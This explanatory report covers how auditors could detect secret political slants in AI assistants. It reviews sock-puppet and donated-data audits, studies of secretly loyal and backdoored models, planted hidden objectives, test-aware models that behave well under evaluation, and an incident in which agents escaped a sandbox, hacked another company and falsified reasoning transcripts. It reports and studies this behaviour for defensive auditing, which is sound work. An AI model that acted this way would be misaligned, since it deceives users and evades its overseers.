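GPT-4o operated the accounts. It read each post and decided, from the persona's description, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. All 80 accounts had the same description, so a consistent difference between the groups had to come from X's response to the changed detail. For persona $p$ and changed detail $k$, the effect is

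$$\tau_{p,k}=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid k,\,p]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{baseline},\,p]$$

where $Y$ could be, for example, the extra share of right-leaning posts that the algorithmic feed shows compared with the chronological one.

The changed details had almost no effect when averaged over all the personas. Within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, and they pointed in different directions. Roughly half of those effects are therefore probably false alarms, and we can't easily tell which ones. But when Morosini and colleagues tested the personas jointly, they rejected, for every outcome, the hypothesis that X responded to the details in the same way for all personas.

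An average can hide a targeted edit in this way. If someone raised Marsh's share by seven points for one of 14 personas, the average would rise by half a point, and detecting that rise would take about 157,000 answers from each group of accounts. Within the affected persona, about 790 answers from each group would be enough. The auditor should therefore test each persona separately and correct for the number of tests, as she does when she tracks many topics.

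*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) used a design closer to what an audit of an answer engine would need. Simulated users built up partisan browsing histories and then sent Google identical election queries every day. The queries came from Google's lists of trending searches, so they matched what real people were typing. An auditor could test an assistant the same way by giving one group of accounts a month of conversations typical of an undecided voter and another group a month typical of a committed voter. Both groups would then ask for the same comparison of the candidates.

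An auditor would have to decide how the assistant learns about a user's trait, and the result may depend on her choice. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) signalled users' traits to language models through a name, an explicit statement or a chat history. On one set of questions, the measured difference between users aged 35 to 54 and users over 55 was 0.009 when users stated their age and −0.019 when a human-written chat history revealed it. Both differences were statistically significant, but they had opposite signs. Most of the other age differences were close to zero. An auditor who tried only one kind of cue could miss an edit that responds to another.

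If an assistant has memory, each test question becomes part of the account's history. After 50 requests to compare Marsh and Dunne, an account no longer resembles that of someone with a passing interest in the election. The auditor can turn memory off, but this may remove the information that the edit uses to select people. Creating many accounts and using each for only a few of the test questions is safer.

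Companies also try to block fake accounts. X temporarily locked some of Morosini and colleagues' accounts until they verified an email address, which interrupted the browsing. The team had spaced out its actions to resemble human browsing and given each account an IP address that matched its supposed location. It also obtained an exception from its university's ethics board, never posted anything, and cites a 2018 US court decision to defend breaking X's terms of service. Researchers outside the US may have no such ruling to rely on. Even if an account that looks automated isn't blocked, it is unreliable for testing because it may receive the answers a company reserves for testers.

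### Answers donated by real users

In data donation, real users give researchers copies of what a service showed them. These users already have the histories and habits that an auditor would otherwise have to invent.

Before Germany's 2017 election, more than 1,500 volunteers let their browsers automatically search Google for the names of 16 parties and politicians. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) report in *What did you see?* that the searches ran every four hours for five weeks. Because every browser searched for the same names on the same schedule, the researchers could compare results across users without worrying that people with different politics had typed different queries.

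A similar project in Germany showed how easily a company can stop such work. In March 2020, the civil society group AlgorithmWatch launched a browser add-on that collected volunteers' Instagram feeds. From April to July 2021, hundreds of volunteers used it to record where politicians' posts appeared. AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm* reports that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung analysed the data and found that posts from the far right appeared higher. A ranking that rewarded popular posts could have produced this result without anyone at Instagram intending it. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July, during the election campaign, after what it described as threats from Facebook, Instagram's owner.

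Donating ChatGPT conversations is legally easier in Europe, where data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their own data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers built a website that explained how to request a chat history from OpenAI. They told the 300 participants about the risks, obtained their explicit consent, collected the files and then surveyed them.

Another team paid ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), software in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers still won't publish the text, because a few years of conversations can reveal enough life events to identify someone. Other investigators therefore can't check a claim of tampering against the original answers unless they get access to those files.

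Data from both projects could help to find tampering, though neither was looking for it. A donated history can show how an assistant answered before anyone began asking it canary questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used the same four-country panel, reports that the exports also include metadata about the model. If undecided voters' questions about Marsh had gone to a different model from everyone else's, the metadata might reveal it. But the company under investigation produces these files, so researchers should check some of them against screenshots or copies captured in the browser.

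The main weakness of old conversations is that donors asked different questions. A donor may have an answer that flatters Marsh, but nobody knows what an unaltered assistant would have written in that conversation. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving all donors the same questions.

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. They also sent the prompts through the API without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API answers but only 35% of the answers from real accounts. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to personalization, though the apps' system prompts may also explain part of it. An auditor who saw only those figures might suspect that someone was suppressing Tesla in the apps.

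They also tried to imitate real users by adding either someone's past conversations or a short user profile to the API requests. On the recommendation questions, answers varied more with the profiles than with the other simulations, and often more than they did for the real accounts. Simulated users can therefore overstate, as well as understate, how much an assistant's answers normally vary. The paper suggests calibrating the simulations against real people's answers, which an auditor could do before relying on thousands of sock puppets.

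#### Who donates, and how many donors it takes

People who donate their conversations differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 users of the chatbot service Character.AI who donated their chat logs with survey participants who didn't. People were more likely to donate if they had used the service for longer, disclosed more to it or were single, and less likely if they had higher well-being. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but could do so only for traits they had measured. If wavering voters were too embarrassed to donate their political conversations, a study could miss the people the edit targeted.

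Detecting tampering that affects few users would also require many donors. If it affected a random 2% of users, a group of 400 donors would include about eight of them. If each asked for one comparison of the candidates, a five-point tilt would change the lean of fewer than one of those eight answers on average. Collecting 1,560 affected answers, one from each person, would take 78,000 donors. Asking each donor more questions is difficult. Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts after people in pilot tests abandoned longer surveys. Automatic collection, as in the German search project, would help, but it would fill the donors' chat histories with test questions.

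Donation therefore works best when the auditor suspects whom the edit targets. She can recruit undecided voters in one district and a matched group elsewhere, and have both groups ask the same questions on the same day. If the answers differ, she can build sock puppets with the donors' traits and vary those traits one at a time.

### Free and paid accounts

Every audit should vary the type of subscription, among other traits. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) asked three OpenAI models the same health questions in March 2026 and collected 1,320 answers. GPT-4o, which had been available to free users until that February, averaged 227 words per answer. GPT-5.2-chat, which ran the ordinary ChatGPT interface, averaged 305, and GPT-5.2-thinking, the paid flagship, averaged 423. The paid model's answers were also the least positive in tone, although the study had limited power to measure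 tone.

The paid model had the highest average bias scores, but this is weak evidence of slant. An automatic classifier produced the scores, and its six supposedly different kinds of bias, such as gender bias and repetition, rose and fell almost together. The model and the wording of the question together explained about 70% of the variation in answer length but no more than about 4% of the variation in any bias score. Scherr also used the API instead of the app.

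Still, the differences in length alone mean that an auditor with a paid account can't assume that free users see the same answers. A difference between the two isn't evidence of tampering either, because companies openly give free and paid users different models. The auditor needs a separate baseline for each type of account, and should become suspicious if the answers from one type move towards Marsh and those from the other don't.

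### Searching for a hidden loyalty

An edit may also depend on circumstances unrelated to the user's account. For example, a model with a secret loyalty behaves normally until it can use a conversation to advance one party's interests.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how well auditors could find such a loyalty by asking questions. They audited models that favoured a particular politician in narrow circumstances, and gave the auditors five levels of knowledge:

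1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The circumstances in which this model's loyalty appears, but not whom it favours.
4. Whom the model favours, but not the circumstances.
5. Both.

The auditors questioned the model in five ways. They asked it directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its reply for it to continue, and wrote the beginning of private notes in which it planned a reply. They also had it continue a plain text outside the usual chat format and write both sides of a conversation they had started. For each technique, they wrote ten prompts and ran each three times, giving 30 answers per model at each level.

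At the first three levels, the auditors made no verified detections in 3,150 answers, whichever technique they used and whichever of the seven altered models they tested. A third of those answers came from auditors who knew the circumstances. Once the auditors knew whom the model favoured, their best result with any technique on any model was five detections in 30 answers (17%), using direct questions. For most combinations of technique and model, they still detected nothing. With so few answers per combination, the differences between techniques could easily be due to chance.

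Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with the model under test. Its scores barely separated the altered models from unaltered ones until the auditors knew both the favoured politician and the circumstances. Even then, false alarms were a problem, because the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. The auditors got a clearer result from one altered model by swapping in the names of four other politicians, the same idea as asking mirrored questions about Marsh and Dunne. With the five questioning techniques, 18% of answers showed the loyalty when the prompts named the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

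The experiment used small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and their hidden behaviour was extreme, encouraging seriously harmful actions on the politician's behalf. If an assistant slanted millions of answers, each altered answer would be harder to recognise, but there would be far more of them to count. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rare, hidden behaviour than about a slant that many users meet. Four of the five techniques also need more control over the text sent to the model than consumer apps usually give, so an outsider testing ChatGPT's app could use only direct questions.

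Knowing who benefits from the tampering makes it easier to find, and auditors can make a reasonable list of candidates. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful individuals could plausibly be the beneficiary, whereas the trigger for an ordinary backdoor could be almost anything. But every candidate needs a thorough test. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 40 possible circumstances, with 20 automated conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. A 5% false-positive rate would also produce about 100 false alarms among the 2,000 combinations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that auditors will probably also need to inspect the training data and the model's internals.

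### Backdoors that questions can't find

Asking more questions provably won't help against one kind of backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. It proves that someone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester who only sends inputs and reads outputs can find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. An efficient tester is one whose computing time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

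The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography relies on it. The backdoor is also not designed to stay hidden from someone who can read the program. A second result covers testers who can inspect the whole model and its training data, but it requires further assumptions and applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, while the networks behind today's assistants have many layers.

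The theorem doesn't show that any deployed assistant has such a backdoor. This kind of backdoor is also poorly suited to a secret political slant, because only someone with a secret key can produce the inputs that trigger it, and undecided voters don't have the key. An edit meant to sway them has to respond to something they would ordinarily type, which an auditor can type too. The owner of an app could get around this by attaching a hidden signal to selected users' questions, but those users could then donate the altered answers to researchers.

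*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later proved that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if the attacker installs it only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor. The proof doesn't show how to obtain those examples.

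*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its methods require the correct answers to have certain mathematical properties. A comparison of Marsh and Dunne has no single correct answer, so these methods are unlikely to remove a political slant.

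## Audits with access inside the company

An auditor working inside the company doesn't have to guess as much. An outside auditor would need to ask about 75,000 questions for a good chance of encountering an edit that affects 2% of users and one question in 500. If that edit is a rule in the software that picks the model, an inside auditor who can read the code might find it in an afternoon.

### What each level of access can establish

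*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes querying a model from inspecting its internals and from seeing "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Someone investigating tampering also needs change logs and interviews with staff.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
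|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Answers have changed, or lean towards Marsh | Which layer is responsible; edits that her questions never trigger |
| Weights and internal activity | The model itself has the slant | Edits to the prompt, routing, retrieval or output |
| Training data | Examples favouring Marsh went into the model | Who chose them and why |
| Change logs, messages and staff | Who made a change, when, and who approved it | Unrecorded changes and spoken orders |

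Outsiders can prove that a fault exists by asking a question that triggers it, but they can't prove that there are none, however many questions they ask. They also can't test the parts of the system separately, so if an assistant stops discussing Dunne's slogan, they can't tell whether the model declined or a filter cut the answer.

Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to conservative or liberal users. An auditor could record the model's internal activity during conversations with both groups, then train a simple program called a probe to tell the groups apart from that activity. If the probe does no better than guessing, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to users' politics. The auditor could run the same test with undecided and committed voters. A successful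 probe would prove little, because the model's internal activity can reflect that a user is undecided for harmless reasons. Even if the probe failed, other software could still be sending undecided voters to a different model.

Camargo proved that answers alone can't show whether a model was retrained or software is adjusting its word probabilities. An auditor inside the company can also run the model without that software and check whether its answers still favour Marsh.

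*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least include asking the system questions, because the answers are evidence of how it behaves. This is right, since reading a system's instructions alone can be misleading, as with the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. But the paper overstates this by calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, because a company can give auditors a different system from the one the public uses.

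### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access matters to an audit. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use in training, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model through an API and didn't find it. With so few teams, the result is suggestive at best, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it doesn't show which of them helped.

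In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

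| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. None of the three requires access to the model's internals, but all require more control over its input than a consumer app allows. Someone testing ChatGPT's app would get a result closer to the 35.5%, and even that overstates what they could achieve, because the agent could write its own system prompts.

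Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes followed false leads from a tool, or had the right evidence and misread it. For example, honesty adjustments often made models admit to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit.

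One of the planted behaviours resembles an edit aimed at a few users. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This let the agent identify the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A model trained to favour Marsh when talking to undecided voters might likewise invent undecided voters.

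For the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results look worse for inside access than those of Marks and colleagues, but the agent had neither the training data nor an earlier version of the model to compare. An auditor at OpenAI could ask for both. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after retraining, and inferred the subject of the retraining much more accurately than it could by asking questions. If an auditor suspects that somebody retrained the model between March and May, this comparison is probably the most promising use of the weights. Narrow retraining leaves unusually clear traces, so the comparison may work less well if the tamperer scattered pro-Marsh examples through a large, ordinary training run.

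### What interpretability tools can do now

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly at a full account of how they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates more on safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their answers and written reasoning may miss more. Another is the growing need to investigate why a model misbehaved. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

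*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes what happened when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. An auditor could use the same technique on a model with a secret loyalty, but it wouldn't help if the company's software recognised her account and sent her to an unaltered model.

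Most of this work is about finding models that act against their developer's wishes. One example is "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", a January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A model that adds one more caveat to Dunne's plans is much harder to catch. If the slant comes from a sentence in the system prompt, an auditor can read that sentence and doesn't need interpretability.

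### Who made the change, and why

Suppose a change test dates a change in the answers to 12 May, and canary questions show that they moved towards Marsh. The auditor asks for everything the company changed on 11 and 12 May, including prompts, routing rules, blocked websites, filters and model files, and compares each item with the previous version. She can easily spot a new sentence in a prompt, but new weights differ from the old ones in billions of numbers, which she can't interpret by reading them.

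She then removes the changes one at a time on a copy of the system, as xAI's engineers did in July 2025. If the lean disappears when she removes a sentence and returns when she restores it, that sentence is a cause. She may also need far fewer answers than an outsider. When a question asks for one name, she can read the model's probability of choosing Marsh directly and see 0.50 without the sentence and 0.55 with it. An outsider would need the usual 1,560 or so answers from each version to detect that difference.

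A good change log records which account made an edit, when, and which account approved it. But someone else may have used the account, or its owner may have followed an order, so the auditor also needs login records, the message or ticket that requested the edit, and separate interviews with the people involved. After the Grok edit of 14 May 2025, xAI presumably had some of this evidence but told the public only that the edit was unauthorized.

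The wording of an edit may be enough to show intent. For example, an instruction to open every comparison with Marsh's record is unlikely to be an accident. Training data are more ambiguous, because an engineer who added 10,000 articles from a pro-Marsh newspaper may have wanted more local news. Casper and colleagues point out that internal test reports show how a developer responded to what it found. If managers learned from an April report that the new articles had moved answers five points towards Marsh, and released the model anyway, they knew about the slant even if they hadn't planned it. Messages that discuss the election, or an instruction to keep the change out of the release notes, would be stronger evidence of intent.

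People who tamper may also destroy the records. Volkswagen, whose employees had deleted documents, pleaded guilty in 2017 to obstruction of justice as well as the emissions fraud.

A recent investigation at OpenAI shows that investigators allowed inside a company can still lack fully reliable records and access to the main model involved. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out better falsifications that it had missed. It also couldn't question the main model,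 which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

Investigators should therefore first demand that the company keep every log and every version of the system. In January 2025, the European Commission similarly ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year.

### Employees as witnesses

An employee may be the only person who knows there is anything to investigate. In May 2016 a former contractor told Gizmodo that curators of Facebook's trending topics list had kept conservative news out of it. The contractor had noted the omissions at the time, which is better evidence than memory. Other former curators denied knowingly suppressing such stories. Facebook investigated and said it had found no systematic bias, though it couldn't rule out isolated improper actions. The contractor's notes could show that some stories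 were missing, but not that anyone had ordered the omissions.

The more people know about an edit, the likelier it is that one of them will talk. If each of $n$ people has an independent 2% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.98^n$$

or about 10% for five people and 64% for 50. One person can edit a system prompt, while retraining a major model usually takes a team. The 2% is only an illustration, and colleagues who all think a practice is normal may all stay quiet. Coupang's review-writing scheme involved thousands of employees and still went on for years.

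Legal protection for employees who speak up is patchy, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law, and secretly favouring a candidate isn't clearly illegal everywhere. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission also accepts anonymous tips about breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.

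California has protected some employees of leading AI developers since January 2026, chiefly when they report a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, so tilting answers towards Marsh wouldn't qualify. An older California law protects employees who report any suspected legal violation to the authorities. An engineer who reported the pro-Marsh edit might be protected only if she reasonably believed it broke a law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers. Someone who went to a newspaper instead would have less legal protection.

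### The EU's new rules for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, which puts it in the most heavily regulated tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. OpenAI has four months to comply with the additional duties, by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

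Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service, including risks to elections, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. The assessment must also consider intentional manipulation of the service. But OpenAI writes the assessment itself, so an owner who had ordered manipulation would be unlikely to disclose it there.

An independent auditor must then check every year whether the company has met its duties. The auditor could approve a thorough risk assessment without looking for a sentence about Marsh. The first audit will also come late. The first companies to be designated, in April 2023, published their audit reports 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same schedule, OpenAI's first report would appear in about spring 2028.

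#### Access for researchers

Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. They could ask OpenAI for the dated versions of its system prompt, or for figures on which newspapers its election answers cite. OpenAI might resist sharing the prompts more than the figures.

In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview, Google's generated summary. Germany's regulator had to assess the request first. If a company refuses on grounds such as commercial secrecy, national regulators can mediate.

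AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* also describes the kind of change that internal records could explain. Google said it wouldn't show Overviews for political topics, but in September 2025 the group easily got them, including several that called Olaf Scholz Germany's chancellor months after he had left office. Overviews on political topics became rarer after the group complained to the regulator, but it couldn't tell whether the complaint was the reason.

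Researchers can't count on quick access. Article 40(4) came into effect 20 months late, and even the risk assessments can be hard to get. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (May 2026) found maladministration in how the Commission handled a request for one large social media company's assessment. The decision came nearly 20 months after the complaint.

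Article 40(12) gives researchers who haven't gone through vetting a right to publicly accessible data. On a social network this includes public posts, but ChatGPT's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, so it isn't clear how much the right covers. If it extended to automated questioning, it would help auditors who now risk breaking OpenAI's terms of service. The Commission enforced this right in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

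The Commission's own powers are better suited to proving tampering. It can demand documents, require explanations of how algorithms work and inspect a company's premises. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

#### Whether the rules cover chat without search

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation may leave most conversations outside the Digital Services Act. A request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be.

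The boundary between search and chat is awkward because, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, ChatGPT's software determines when to search the web. Two voters could ask for the same comparison of Marsh and Dunne, and only one might get an answer based on a search. If chat is exempt, a tamperer could move election questions out of the law's reach by having the assistant answer them without searching.

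Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be included as one of the service's "related systems", whose risks Article 34 covers. This reading is reasonable for tampering in particular, because the same model, and perhaps the same system prompt, may produce both kinds of answer. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", a description that OpenAI didn't contest, but it hasn't designated the chat function in its own right.

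Google's generated answers may be the first test of the law. Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission in April 2026 to assess AI Overviews and the related AI Mode. The request arose from a complaint by newspaper publishers about their losses and media pluralism, not about a secret political slant.

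### What American authorities can demand

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA's yearly audits or researcher access, so an investigation happens only if an authority chooses to open one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from a company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices.

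A company that promised not to steer its users and then secretly favoured Marsh might fit that description. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their decisions about the product. The company would probably reply that the First Amendment protects what its assistant writes about candidates. That defence is stronger against an order to make answers neutral than against a penalty for a false promise.

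In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report described an inquiry into political slant, but the FTC could use the same kind of demand to obtain edit logs and internal messages. State attorneys general can also investigate under their own consumer protection laws.

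Compared with the EU's yearly audit, a demand of this kind can target one suspected edit, and people who lie under oath risk prosecution. But the FTC needs a reason to suspect the company, and that reason will usually have to come from outside measurements or an employee.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what she may see

Under the DSA, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids fees that depend on the result. It also bars an auditor from selling the company other services related to the audit in the year before or after, and from auditing the company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor still has a financial reason to keep the company happy during those ten years.

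A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. An AI audit involves more judgement than a pollution reading, which if anything gives a friendly auditor more room to favour the company. A regulator could copy the design by collecting a fee from each company and assigning auditors itself.

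Advance notice is a problem mainly for tests of the running system, because the company can remove the edit before the auditor arrives. The logs should still show the removal. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes independent evaluators who work inside the developer and test its safety claims, and announces a first pilot with OpenAI. The company would find it harder to prepare for evaluators who were there every day, but they would depend on its goodwill unless a law guaranteed their access.

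Companies also object that auditors could leak trade secrets. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They suggest that auditors could either test the weights remotely, without being able to copy them, or work in a secure room at the company. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also note that AI companies routinely recruit one another's researchers, who may take more know-how with them than an auditor would.

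Users' privacy is a better reason to limit access. Conversations with an assistant can reveal illnesses, family troubles and political opinions, and an audit that opened millions of them to a government would do serious harm even if it caught a tamperer. The auditor can usually start without reading conversations. Prompts, routing rules, blocked websites and edit logs contain little about users, and she can ask her own questions on a copy of the system. If she suspects that only some users got altered answers, the company's computers could count how often each rule applied and show her only the totals.

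The hardest objection to answer is that the authority ordering the audit may itself want to skew the assistant's answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, a Republican, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He presented this as a consumer protection matter. But a company facing such a demand may find it easier to change the answer than to defend it, in which case the investigation would itself skew the assistant's answers.

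If Marsh were in office, a regulator loyal to Marsh could use an audit in the same way, or find a real edit in Marsh's favour and not report it. One safeguard is to let auditors examine and report changes but not prescribe the assistant's answers. Another is to have the governing party and the opposition each nominate some of the auditors, give all the auditors the same records, and let any of them publish a dissent.

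## Proving which system is being served

An auditor's clearance applies only to the version of the assistant she examined. If she finishes on 1 March and someone adds a sentence favoring one candidate to the system prompt on 2 March, her report no longer describes the system voters are using. The company could also have shown her a clean copy from the start. To rely on her report, voters need a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from the system she evaluated to the one that answers their questions. It has to cover the prompt, filters, routing and retrieval as well as the model.

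Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that replacing a widely used model with an unaudited one is probably the easiest way to put a secretly loyal AI into service. It also suggests, as an outsider's guess, that the leading companies don't reliably prevent such swaps.

### What companies let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and whether an outsider can trace published safety tests to the model in use. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though a low score shows poor disclosure rather than misconduct.

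One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so small differences in rank mean little. The results where every company scored zero are more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

All nine companies give their models versioned names, but a name can stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, through ten documented releases of the model behind it. Only two of the nine publish a list of which snapshot each general name currently refers to.

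None of the nine lets an outsider match an answer to the evaluation of the system that produced it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't specify which of the dated snapshots, such as the API's "gpt-5-2025-08-07", OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest, since its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic that this snapshot is answering them.

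Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. This is the most serious gap for detecting political tampering, because an auditor can study a snapshot through the API for months without knowing whether the public ever uses it.

### Published system prompts

Publishing the system prompt takes little effort and addresses the layer that is probably easiest to tamper with. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight leading companies, Anthropic and xAI, published theirs. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report is written for regulators, so voters can't use it to check an assistant.

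xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the unauthorized edit about South Africa. In July, a line that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts turned out to be missing from the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. Staff were posting the prompts by hand, and he suggested having each new prompt published automatically when it went live. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed recent updates to several other projects, but the last update to the prompts was from 18 November 2025. Either the company had left Grok's instructions alone for almost ten months, which is hard to believe, or it had stopped publishing them.

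Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, with dates and earlier versions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian version of one of these pages, has an entry from 9 November 2026. Willison's *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) describes a program he uses to check the prompts every day and list the changed words. He has an OpenAI model summarise the changes because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. If a sentence about Marsh appeared in the published text, somebody would probably notice within days.

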